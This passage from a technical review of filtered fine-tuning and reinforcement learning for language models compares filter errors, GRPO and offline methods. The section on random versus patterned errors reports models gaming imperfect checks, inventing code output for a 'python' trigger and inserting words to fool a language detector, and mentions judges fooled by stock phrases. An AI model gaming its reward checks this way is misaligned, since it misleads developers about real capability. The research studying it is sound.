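| Replace a quarter of the kept solutions with wrong ones | −1.58 | −2.23 to −0.95 |
| Split a 25% error rate evenly between the two | −0.87 | −1.56 to −0.18 |

Hiding correct solutions did little harm because the number of solutions kept per problem was fixed. Suppose a problem has 20 correct solutions and the developer wants four. If the filter hides 15, five remain, so the developer still gets four correct solutions. They are different solutions, but on these problems one correct solution seems to be about as useful as another. A false positive does more harm because it takes the place of a correct solution.

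A wrong solution does more harm than just taking the place of a correct one. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the clean set without replacing it, and the score fell by 0.91 points, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Replacing the removed quarter with copies of the remaining correct solutions caused no measurable drop, but replacing it with wrong solutions lowered the score by 2.17 points. A developer who cannot fill a quota with high-scoring solutions should therefore leave it short or repeat good solutions rather than lower the threshold.

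### When false rejections become expensive

False rejections do little harm only while enough correct solutions remain. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 48 attempts have a 9% chance of containing no correct solution. If the filter rejects three quarters of the correct solutions at random, the chance that none remain rises to 55%. For a problem the model solves half the time, that chance is only 0.2%. An overly strict filter thus removes the hardest problems first. Zhou and colleagues avoided this effect by keeping the number of solutions to each problem unchanged.

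Real filters can also concentrate their false rejections on particular tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined programs that language models had written to check the work of AI agents. Across the models, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every attempt at their task, correct or not. In one batch, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers did so. A developer filtering with that batch would lose every trajectory for about a third of the tasks, however many they sampled.

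A third danger is that the filter always rejects the same correct method, such as counting in boxes in the pencil problem. The masking experiment applied the same rate to every problem, so it gives no evidence about this.

The stricter launch check also takes more computation. It accepted 8% of the first round's projects, so filling a training set of a given size took about 12 times as many samples as with the lenient check. Later rounds need fewer samples because the model succeeds more often.

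### Sampling more with a strict or a lenient filter

Zhou and colleagues tested on the programming problems whether drawing more samples can make up for a weak filter. They combined each of two filters with either 8 or 32 sampled solutions per problem, and kept every training set at 900 solutions. The strict filter accepted solutions that passed every test, and the partial filter accepted those that passed at least half of the tests but not all.

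The larger sampling budget raised the held-out success rate by 1.62 points with the strict filter and by 0.31 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, with the partial filter. The strict filter with 8 samples beat the partial filter with 32 by 1.78 points while requiring a quarter of the sampling and checking.

The extra samples add harder problems, and Rao and colleagues found that more of the accepted solutions to such problems are wrong. The contrast here is larger than a developer would usually see, because the partial filter by definition accepts no fully correct solution. A lenient reward model would accept some, so extra samples might help more.

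### The same errors under online training

The ranking of the two errors does not hold in online training with GRPO. Zhou and colleagues trained with one filter that rejected 25% of correct solutions and another that accepted 25% of incorrect ones. Both filters have a Youden's index of 0.75, so by Rad and colleagues' analysis they should have had similar effects.

GRPO penalises rejected solutions, so a false rejection trains the model away from a correct solution. False rejections also increase the number of updates. With an exact filter, 49% of the groups of eight solutions produced no update because all eight received the same reward. False acceptances reduced this share to 37%, and false rejections reduced it to 14%. False rejections had the larger effect because they can occur in groups where every solution is correct, while false acceptances cannot.

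Judged by the exact check, the models' own attempts during training succeeded 69.6% of the time with the exact filter, 62.9% with false acceptances and 60.8% with false rejections. On held-out problems, the model trained with false rejections scored 1.90 points lower than the one trained with false acceptances, but the interval for the difference runs from −5.08 to +0.96. These results don't settle which error is worse in online training, but false rejections are clearly no longer harmless.

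*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports online training runs in which language-model judges scored Qwen3-8B's programs. Some judges that accepted most correct programs still gave poor training rewards. But the experiment had only one training run per judge, so it cannot separate the effect of accepting incorrect programs from the effect of rejecting correct ones.

### Better and worse filters in practice

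Constructed errors make for clean comparisons, but real filters differ in many ways at once. He and colleagues built better unit tests for competitive programming. A language model writes programs that generate test inputs, including some meant to break plausible but wrong or slow solutions, and human-written solutions supply the expected outputs. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they compared the precision of their tests with that of an existing set, TACO:

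| Problem difficulty | TACO tests | HardTestGen tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 76% | 95% |
| 3 | 54% | 71% |
| 4 and above | 18% | 56% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five programs that passed the TACO tests were wrong. The tests' precision fell with difficulty, as Bayes' rule predicts, and also depended on the model that wrote the programs. For GPT-4o, 63% of the programs that passed on the hardest problems were correct.

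He and colleagues then sampled five solutions to each problem from Qwen3-4B and kept 4,989 problems that had at least one passing and one failing solution. They fine-tuned the model on one solution per problem, chosen in three ways, and tested it on 105 problems.

| Training data | Solved at first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failing solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |
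| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |

The passing solutions gave the best retrained model, but it still succeeded less often at the first attempt than the original model. So a good filter does not guarantee that retraining helps. These differences amount to a few problems each, and it would be odd if random solutions were really worse than failing ones, so the exact order deserves little weight. With GRPO training instead, the new tests raised the first-attempt rate to 39.4%, while the TACO tests lowered it to 37.0%.

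In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested learned filters, which makes their experiment more relevant to reward models. They generated 64 solutions to each problem in the GSM8K and MATH training sets, filtered them with different language-model judges, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the solutions each judge accepted. The model did better on three mathematics tests when the judge was gpt-oss-20b, which judges 95% of the benchmark's solutions correctly, than when it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which judges 73% correctly. This supports the claim that a more accurate learned filter gives a better retrained model, but it does not show how much each type of error contributed.

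The judges could also see the correct answer to each problem, and most lost between 5 and 19 points of accuracy without it. Reward models that score a solution without a reference answer picked the correct one of two solutions at most 78% of the time. A developer with no reference answers would therefore have considerably weaker filters than the best one in this experiment.

### Filtering steps instead of trajectories

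A failed trajectory may contain many good steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tried to use these steps to train a software agent. They started from a stronger model's attempts to fix software, 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, classified using unit tests. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled the steps of the failed attempts. During training, the harmful steps stayed in the context but did not count towards the loss, so the agent could learn to recover from an error without learning to make it.

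An agent trained on all 10,000 unfiltered trajectories fixed 28.5% of test issues. Ordinary filtering, which kept only successful trajectories, raised this to 30.9%, and step filtering raised it to 32.2%. Step filtering's 1.3-point advantage over ordinary filtering is modest, since two training runs on the same data can differ by about 1.1 points. The agents trained with these two filtering methods both solved 45.8% of issues within seven attempts.

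The labels were poor. On 444 steps that people had checked, the labelling model found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. Also removing flagged steps from successful trajectories lowered the result to 29.4%. Harmful steps are presumably rarer in those trajectories, so a larger share of the flags would have been wrong.

Both kinds of filtering contributed much less than the trajectories themselves. The student model fixed 7.0% of issues before training, and training on the failed trajectories alone raised this to about 28.5%. Those trajectories have a precision of zero by the programming experiment's measure, yet they produced most of the gain, probably because they came from a stronger model and consisted mostly of sensible steps. This result is a reason not to treat the proportional relation that Zhou and colleagues found, for a model learning from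 its own short programs, as a general law.

### Models that filter their own outputs

When no reference answers or tests exist, a developer can ask the model to judge its own solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Gemma 3 4B judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers kept solutions on which at least 60% of the verdicts agreed. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, so the experiment is offline but not RFT.

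Training used puzzles with two or three people, and testing went up to eight. Self-filtering raised accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% when exact labels replaced the model's verdicts, so it achieved about 62% of the gain from exact labels. Accuracy reached 44.1% after three self-filtered rounds, and 53.2% after one self-filtered round followed by one with exact labels.

This is a surprisingly good result for a very weak filter. On a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the model accepted 26 of the correct and 21 of the wrong. It solved 62% of the two- and three-person puzzles before training, and filtering with those error rates would raise the share of correct solutions only to 67%. The sample is small, so the filter may be better than it appears. Some of the gain may also come from learning the required answer format, which a filter could encourage even if it were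 poor at checking logic.

The method worked less well elsewhere. A 1-billion-parameter model got worse at three of the four voting thresholds Qi and colleagues tried, although exact labels improved it. On a broader set of reasoning problems, many without checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500. The most encouraging result came from a 12-billion-parameter model that revised its solutions after giving itself feedback. It reached 52.8% on the puzzles, compared with 53.6% with exact labels.

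### Random errors and errors with a pattern

In the programming experiment, no rule favoured one kind of wrong solution over another, so the wrong solutions had little in common for the language model to learn. A reward model, however, does favour some kinds of mistake. If it overrates a polished layout, for example, many of the wrong trajectories it accepts will have one, and the language model can learn that style much more easily than it can learn 236 unrelated bugs.

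Errors of this sort are easy to trigger in some learned filters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols or stock phrases that open reasoning raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Another study they cite found that simple patterns fooled judges that write out their verdicts, but not verifiers that classify a solution directly. Such verifiers are closer to an ordinary reward model, though their resistance to these patterns does not rule out subtler preferences.

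Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with patterned ones in online training. They trained two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and introduced one kind of error at a time into an otherwise exact check. With the exact check, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

| Error added to the exact check | Result |
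|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Reject correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Reject correct answers written in English | Much slower learning, then recovery |
| Accept answers close to the correct number | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accept anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
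| Accept anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

False negatives that followed a pattern did little lasting damage because the models learned to avoid the pattern. When the check rejected responses in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

The two trigger words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The model rewarded for "Certainly" began its responses with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while the model rewarded for "python" wrote out code and invented the output. To predict whether a pattern would make accuracy collapse or level off, Egashira and colleagues took all responses containing it and averaged the advantage that the exact check would assign them. Initially common patterns tended to cause collapse if this average was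 negative and levelling off if it was positive.

The filter's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained models would be. When the check accepted only answers slightly above the correct number, or only those slightly below, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted both. But the trained models were worse, apparently because the one-sided errors pushed them towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

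A single offline round is safer than this, whereas online training keeps rewarding invented output as it spreads. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and in another 10% of its attempts invents the output of some Python code and gets a wrong answer. If the filter accepts only these two groups, two-thirds of the set it keeps is correct, so an ideal refit would raise accuracy from 20% to 67%. The filter's false positive rate would rise from 12.5% to 100%, because every remaining wrong answer would contain invented output. A real model might end up below 67% after one offline round, since imitating the look of code is easier than doing the arithmetic correctly.

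The average that Egashira and colleagues use is still informative offline. Passing half of the tests tends to go with being a good program, which may be why training only on such near misses helped in the programming experiment. A developer could take a feature that a reward model seems to overrate, such as length or a confident tone, and use some true labels to check whether the base policy's trajectories with that feature are better or worse than average. If they are worse, the proportional relation between precision and gain is probably too optimistic, although no one has yet run the precision experiment with a reward model's own false positives.

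Using an exact check in some training steps can limit the damage. One step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost performance in runs where accuracy had levelled off, but runs where it had collapsed needed the check in half the steps. In most of these runs, the models still produced the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

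## Experiments that compare filtered fine-tuning with other training methods

An exact filter keeps wrong answers out of the training set, but single-round RFT has other weaknesses. It samples all its trajectories before training, so they soon stop matching the model's current policy. It also discards failed attempts, and most of its data come from problems the base policy already solves. GRPO differs in all three respects, so comparing the two methods with the same exact filter shows the combined effect of these weaknesses.

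### RFT and GRPO on the same problems

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares filtered fine-tuning with other training methods on artificial arithmetic problems. In one problem, the model must square the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, reverse the digits of each square, and give the median of the results, using the lower of the two middle values (the answer is 652). A program checks the model's final number against the correct one.

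Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three sets of problems. The easy and mixed sets had 100 problems each. The curated set had the 73 mixed problems that the base policy had solved at least once, but not every time, in eight attempts. For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions per problem from the base policy and fine-tuned on the correct ones. GRPO sampled 19,200 solutions from the current policy over 300 steps, the same total as RFT on the easy and mixed sets. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for RFT on each set but used a single existing recipe for GRPO, so the tuning favoured RFT.

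The base policy solved 67.3% of 300 new problems. The retrained models, averaged over three runs, did as follows:

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

On the curated set, the 95% interval for the difference between GRPO and RFT is 6.7 to 15.1 points. GRPO had more samples than RFT there (19,200 versus 14,016), but that can't explain much of the gap, because the gap is nearly as large on the other two sets.

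RFT hardly changed the base policy's accuracy, so the gap between RFT and GRPO is about as large as GRPO's gain over the base policy. These figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When Chaudhry sampled solutions at random instead, RFT raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a GRPO run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so RFT may mainly have taught the model to finish its solutions properly.

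Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from the hardest third of the test problems. The base policy solved 29% of these, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%.

The GRPO models also wrote longer solutions, and Chaudhry counted any solution that ran past a length limit as wrong. GRPO would still lead by 6 to 8 points if every cut-off RFT solution were counted as right. On a separate set of problems harder than any in training, the limit cut off so many GRPO solutions that Chaudhry drew no conclusion. In a later check with double the limit, GRPO led on the curated set by 15.0 points on the ordinary test and 11.5 on the harder one.

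The experiment covers one synthetic task, one base model and three training runs per method. The RFT runs all drew on the same pool of sampled solutions, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty. RFT had at most 100 problems and made several passes over dozens of solutions to each. A larger set of problems might have helped RFT more than it helped GRPO.

RFT did not always use less compute than GRPO, either. On the mixed set, an RFT training run took 7 GPU-hours plus a share of the initial sampling, compared with 27 GPU-hours for GRPO. On the easy set, RFT took 21 GPU-hours, more than GRPO's 15.5, because 72% of the samples went into the training set and the best RFT setting made eight passes over them.

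### Stale samples

To test how much fresh samples matter, Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the curated problems, with 64 samples per problem in each round. The samples for the second and third rounds came from the retrained policy. Accuracy reached 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead over single-round RFT.

This estimate is rough. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The repeated version also trained on more solutions, since the improved policy produced more correct ones. And we can't tell from three refreshes what 300 would do. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of more frequent resampling, learning from failures, a higher learning rate and more samples.

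Other studies suggest that frequent resampling could close much of the gap. Chaudhry reports that Xiong and colleagues, in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on successful samples, was competitive with GRPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to ignoring problems on which every sample fails, which success-only training also does. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO amounts to repeated filtered fine-tuning, and report that such a method performs about as well as GRPO. Their method also uses failed samples, so their result is weaker evidence about success-only training.

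These results need not conflict with Chaudhry's. Both of the other teams drew new samples from the current policy at every iteration, while Chaudhry did not test RFT with resampling at every step. The number of problems also differed (Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000), so fresh samples alone may not fully explain the difference in results.

The value of resampling also depends on how many tasks the first round leaves unsolved. Zhou and colleagues gained far more from later rounds in game generation, where the first round had produced no usable project for most training briefs. Chaudhry's initial samples included a correct solution to 95 of the 100 mixed problems, so only five remained for later rounds to solve.

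Qin and Springenberg try to get the benefit of resampling without drawing new samples. Their importance-weighted fine-tuning, which keeps the lower bound behind RFT tighter as the policy moves, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^+}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{lag}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{lag}}$ is a slightly older copy of the policy in training. Solutions that have become more likely count for more, as they would if the developer sampled again.

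In the two-action example, one round of plain fine-tuning ends with the model choosing the better action two-thirds of the time. At that point the weights are 4/3 for the better action and 2/3 for the other. They change the 2:1 ratio in the data to 4:1, the same ratio a second round of sampling would give, and continued weighted training ends with the model choosing the better action every time.

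The weights cannot add a solution that the original samples lack. They also have less effect when the filter is an exact check on written solutions, because an ideal refit makes every kept solution to a problem more likely by the same factor. The weights then differ only between problems, and are larger for problems that the base policy rarely solved. Any gain from the weights has to come from correcting an imperfect refit.

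If each of a solution's 500 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the weight of the whole solution is about 20,000, so Qin and Springenberg clip and shrink the ratios to limit the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces and reached 66.7% on AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems. Plain fine-tuning reached 56.7%, a difference of three problems, and the two methods scored almost the same on MATH-500. The traces came from another model whose probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting policy in place of $\pi_0$. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about retraining a policy on its own filtered samples.

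### Learning from failures

The obvious objective for a fixed dataset of successes and failures, which raises the log-probability of every success and lowers that of every failure, has no upper bound. The gain from successes is limited because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, but each tenfold cut in a failure's probability improves the objective by another 2.3. In online training, the policy rarely samples a solution that it has made unlikely, so it mostly stops pushing that solution down. In an offline dataset, the failure keeps the same weight however unlikely it becomes. All solutions share the same parameters, so lowering one solution's probability far enough disrupts the probabilities of the others.

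Le Roux and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, using a check on the final answer. The model improved at first, but by the end of training most of its output was degenerate. Their own method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), follows the gradient

$$\sum_{\text{successes}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\;-\;\sum_{\text{failures}}\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)},\,1\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

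Successes count fully, as in RFT. A failure's weight shrinks with its probability, so the objective has an upper limit.

Training on the successes alone was also stable, but it produced a substantially less accurate model than TOPR did. Because both runs used the same pool of samples, this is the clearest evidence in this section that failures are worth keeping. TOPR mainly reduced the number of questions that the model rarely or never answered correctly. On MATH, it nearly doubled the base model's first-attempt accuracy. Some of that gain came from formatting, since the checker rejected any solution without the phrase "The answer is" and the model omitted it far less often after TOPR.

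Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between successes and failures by subtracting a constant from every reward. With equal numbers of each and rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting 0.6 gives weights of 0.4 and −1.6, so successes carry 20% of the total absolute weight. Accuracy on both datasets peaked when successes carried about 10% to 20% of the weight, whereas in RFT they carry all of it.

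Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, limit the effect of failures differently. They replace the log-probability with the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i R_i\,\bar\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \bar\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Since $\bar\pi_\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, no single failure can improve the loss by more than 1.

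The two brakes differ greatly in strength. The table shows how much weight a failed 500-token solution has left, from a starting weight of 1, after training has made each of its tokens less likely.

| Fall in each token's probability | No brake | TOPR | PCL-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.61 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1 | almost 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | almost 0 | 0.50 |

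TOPR therefore stops penalising a long failure almost as soon as the policy begins to avoid it. This is safe but may waste much of the information in long reasoning traces. Lu and colleagues' loss function keeps penalising a failure until its typical tokens become unlikely, so it uses failures more fully but offers weaker protection.

Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 6,068 hard problems from a 32-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the answers with reference solutions. They dropped problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, along with very long correct answers, which left 14,512 correct answers and 15,703 incorrect ones. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% and the average response became 36% longer. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.6% and the average response became 53%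 longer.

So offline training can still improve a strong model, but the gains were about one and a half problems on one exam and less than half a problem on the other. Lu and colleagues present the method as an alternative to GRPO, but they did not run GRPO or success-only training on the same problems, so it is unclear how much training on failures contributed.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning can use graded scores as well as right-or-wrong ones. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) maximise $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, which multiplies each trajectory's fine-tuning loss by its score. This is RFT when the scores are 0 and 1, but with graded scores the model imitates low-scoring trajectories weakly instead of discarding them. Training stays stable because no weight is negative.

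In the pencil example, weighting by the raw score would preserve more variety than filtering at a threshold of 0.7, because it would keep solution 5, the correct one that counts in boxes. But it would also keep all five wrong solutions, so an ideal refit would be right 53% of the time, compared with 67% after filtering.

A second version subtracts the average score for the problem and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Below-average trajectories then get negative weights, and the objective has no upper limit. Nothing in the method prevents a collapse, so its stability presumably depends on training for only one pass over a small dataset.

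Mukherjee and colleagues tested both versions on conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions over three turns. GPT-4o scored each conversation, so the filter is learned. The standardised version had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 experiments. On science questions with written reasoning, it reached 79.9%, compared with 69.9% for fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring conversations. Without written reasoning, fine-tuning on only those conversations was slightly better, at 79.7% against 77.8%.

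The judge's scores did not always rise with accuracy. On questions about databases, the standardised version raised accuracy from 20% to 65%, but the average score fell from 5.65 to 4.87 out of 10. The method is supposed to optimise the score directly, yet it lowered the score on these new problems, so the gain in accuracy is poor evidence for the theory behind the method.

An older method, Q-SFT (2024), learns the value of each step. Hong and colleagues minimise, for each recorded action $a$ in situation $s$,

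$$-\,w\log p_\theta(a\mid s)-\frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{a'\ne a}\log p_\theta(a'\mid s)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The weight $w$ estimates the reward still to come, assuming the best continuation, and lies between 0 and 1. A low-value action loses probability to its alternatives. Because both terms keep the form of ordinary fine-tuning with non-negative weights, the loss does not reward driving any probability to zero. The final policy multiplies an imitation policy's probabilities by $\exp(\beta p_\theta)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the learned values count.

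In principle, Q-SFT can combine the good half of one failed trajectory with the good half of another, which RFT cannot. On a simulated shopping site, a 345-million-parameter model scored 0.63 with Q-SFT and 0.55 with fine-tuning. On household tasks, a larger model trained with Q-SFT succeeded at cleaning objects 19% of the time and cooling them 18% of the time, while fine-tuning never succeeded at either. But the fine-tuned models had imitated every trajectory, good and bad, so these experiments do not show that Q-SFT beats filtered fine-tuning.

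Penalising failures is riskier with a learned reward model because the policy then learns to avoid correct solutions that the reward model underrates, as also happens under GRPO.

### Too many easy problems

RFT keeps more solutions to problems that the base policy solves more often, so easy problems dominate its training data. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept solutions (7%). Each hard problem had about 18 kept solutions on average, compared with 112 for each of the others.

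Chaudhry had predicted that training RFT on the curated set would recover most of GRPO's advantage, because that set contains the problems GRPO can learn from. RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated set than on the full mixed set, a difference small enough to be noise. Curation did not correct the imbalance. It also removed 20 of the 34 hard problems because the base policy had failed all eight initial attempts, although at least 15 of these had a correct solution among the 192 later samples.

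GRPO samples a group of eight attempts at every problem it selects, and gets no gradient from a problem once all eight succeed. On the mixed set, the share of groups with no gradient rose from under 30% early in training to between 61% and 70% at the end, so training shifted towards the problems that the policy still sometimes failed.

However, imbalance cannot fully explain the gap. GRPO trained only on easy problems reached 74.3%, higher than every version of RFT, and solved 41% of the hard test problems. Something other than exposure to hard problems must have helped, though the three runs ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%.

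Capping the number of solutions per problem would be a direct test, but Chaudhry did not try it. Le Roux and colleagues came close with a method called Anna Karenina sampling. They drew 64 solutions to each problem, kept only the first success and filled the rest of the training set with random failures. After several rounds on GSM8K, first-attempt accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled uniformly from all solutions. The method changes both the balance between problems and the share of failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The method also worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where successes were scarce.

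### Diversity and repeated attempts

Training can make a policy more reliable and still reduce the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a policy solves each of two problems 10% of the time. With 64 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

An ideal refit to exactly filtered data would not do this, because it preserves the relative probabilities of the correct solutions. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence that training minimises. Their Lean experiment, in which GRPO raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256, also included a method with a setting $\alpha$ that moves between the forward and reverse KL divergences. The method samples online and gives each proof the reward

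$$\min\!\left(\Big(\frac{q(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\Big)^{1-\alpha}-1,\;M\right)$$

where $q$ is the exactly filtered base policy and $M$ is a cap, set at 10. A wrong proof gets −1, and a correct proof that already has its target probability gets 0. If a correct proof is 16 times less likely than it should be, it gets 7 when $\alpha=0.25$ but only 0.003 when $\alpha=0.999$. Low values of $\alpha$ therefore protect rare proofs, while high values treat all correct proofs almost alike.

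Training with $\alpha=0.25$ gave the highest pass@256 of the methods Kruszewski and colleagues compared, and only three problems became unsolvable after training. GRPO made many moderately difficult problems easy but left more of the others unsolved in 256 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof 16 times. The original model solved more problems than the GRPO-trained model once each had 16 attempts per problem.

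Plain RFT minimises the forward divergence on a fixed pool of samples, so it might seem to offer the same protection. Kruszewski and colleagues did not test it. Chaudhry did, on the first 100 test problems:

| Model | Sampled accuracy, all 300 problems | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| RFT, mixed set | 54.4% | 84.9% | 96.3% |
| Three rounds of RFT, curated set | 58.5% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
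| GRPO, mixed set | 77.1% | 91.5% | 96.3% |

RFT kept no more of the base policy's range than GRPO did, even though it improved reliability much less. But the base policy already solved 98 of the 100 problems, so there was little room for a benefit to show, and a difference of two problems may be due to chance.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests the two halves of the training signal separately. Reinforcing only the correct samples raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large $k$, while penalising only the incorrect ones often matched GRPO. Training only on successes may therefore reduce diversity as well as accuracy, even when every trajectory is correct.

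## Audits of filters and of the datasets developers build with them

In the controlled experiments, researchers knew how precise their filters were because they had inserted the errors themselves. A developer who filters real trajectories has to measure precision by comparing the filter's decisions with more reliable judgements.

### What developers report about their filters

Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023) were an early major release trained with a learned filter. Meta fine-tuned them on the responses that a reward model scored highest among N samples (Best-of-N).

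DeepSeek applied filtering to long reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a project that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs from DeepSeek's own report. DeepSeek fine-tuned on thousands of long reasoning traces, ran reinforcement learning, and then fine-tuned again on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, using rejection sampling. For R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards because it found that neural reward models may lead to reward hacking at large scale. It also tried process reward models but dropped them, partly because individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check.

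Four papers give enough numbers to calculate an acceptance rate. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer questions about weather data, and *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) trains them to rank items for recommendation. *Marathoner* (2026) trains an agent for long computer tasks, and *CacheRL* (2026) trains one to call tools.

| Work | Main test for acceptance | Sampled | Passed | Rate |
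|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zephyrus-R1*, 4B model | Right answer, required tool used | about 5,700 | 1,801 | 32% |
| *Zephyrus-R1*, 27B model | Right answer, required tool used | about 5,700 | 3,125 | 55% |
| *Reasoning Reranking* | Known right item ranked first | 8 for each of 6,000 prompts | 1,940, at most one per prompt | 32% of prompts |
| *Marathoner* | All unit tests pass | 53,000 tasks in each of 3 agent programs | 40,820 | 26% |
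| *CacheRL* | GPT-5 scores the answer at least 3 out of 5 | 1,527 | 673 | 44% |

Only the last filter is learned. *Reasoning Reranking* also reports retention by the number of items to rank, a rough measure of difficulty. Two-thirds of its prompts contributed nothing to the training set.

This table doesn't report precision, the share of accepted trajectories that are correct, and the counts aren't enough to calculate it. If 26% of runs pass their unit tests, 95% of those passing runs could be correct, or only 50%, depending on how many broken programs also pass. The counts also don't show how many good trajectories the filters rejected.

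The trajectories often come from a teacher model that is stronger than the student being trained. *Marathoner* samples from Kimi K3 and fine-tunes the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B for five epochs. *VSearcher* (2026) trains on 1,301 search trajectories from Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging the final answers. The kept data can then include solutions that the student would almost never have sampled. As a result, the limits imposed by coverage depend on the teacher, and the lower bound that links fine-tuning to reinforcement learning no longer starts from the student's success rate.

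A dataset described as "filtered" may not have been filtered for correctness. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write, refine and grade proofs for 15,879 hard problems, which yielded 414,890 "quality-filtered" examples. They selected proofs for completeness and format. They used correctness scores to select the examples that teach grading, keeping every valid trace that gave a proof full or half marks but only a subsample of those that gave it zero.

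*K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models, describes fine-tuning the largest model on 280 billion tokens with no filter for correctness, then replaying the correct trajectories during a final 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. The team also converted 30 public datasets into 16.6 million "accepted" examples, and warns that passing its validator means only that an example has the right structure and format.

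Some developers place filtering between two stages of online training. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, the developers sampled four solutions per query from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions with right answers and favoured queries on which the retained solutions agreed. They then retrained from the original pre-trained checkpoint and ran more reinforcement learning. Favouring agreement should remove some lucky guesses, but it also further increases the share of easy queries in the data.

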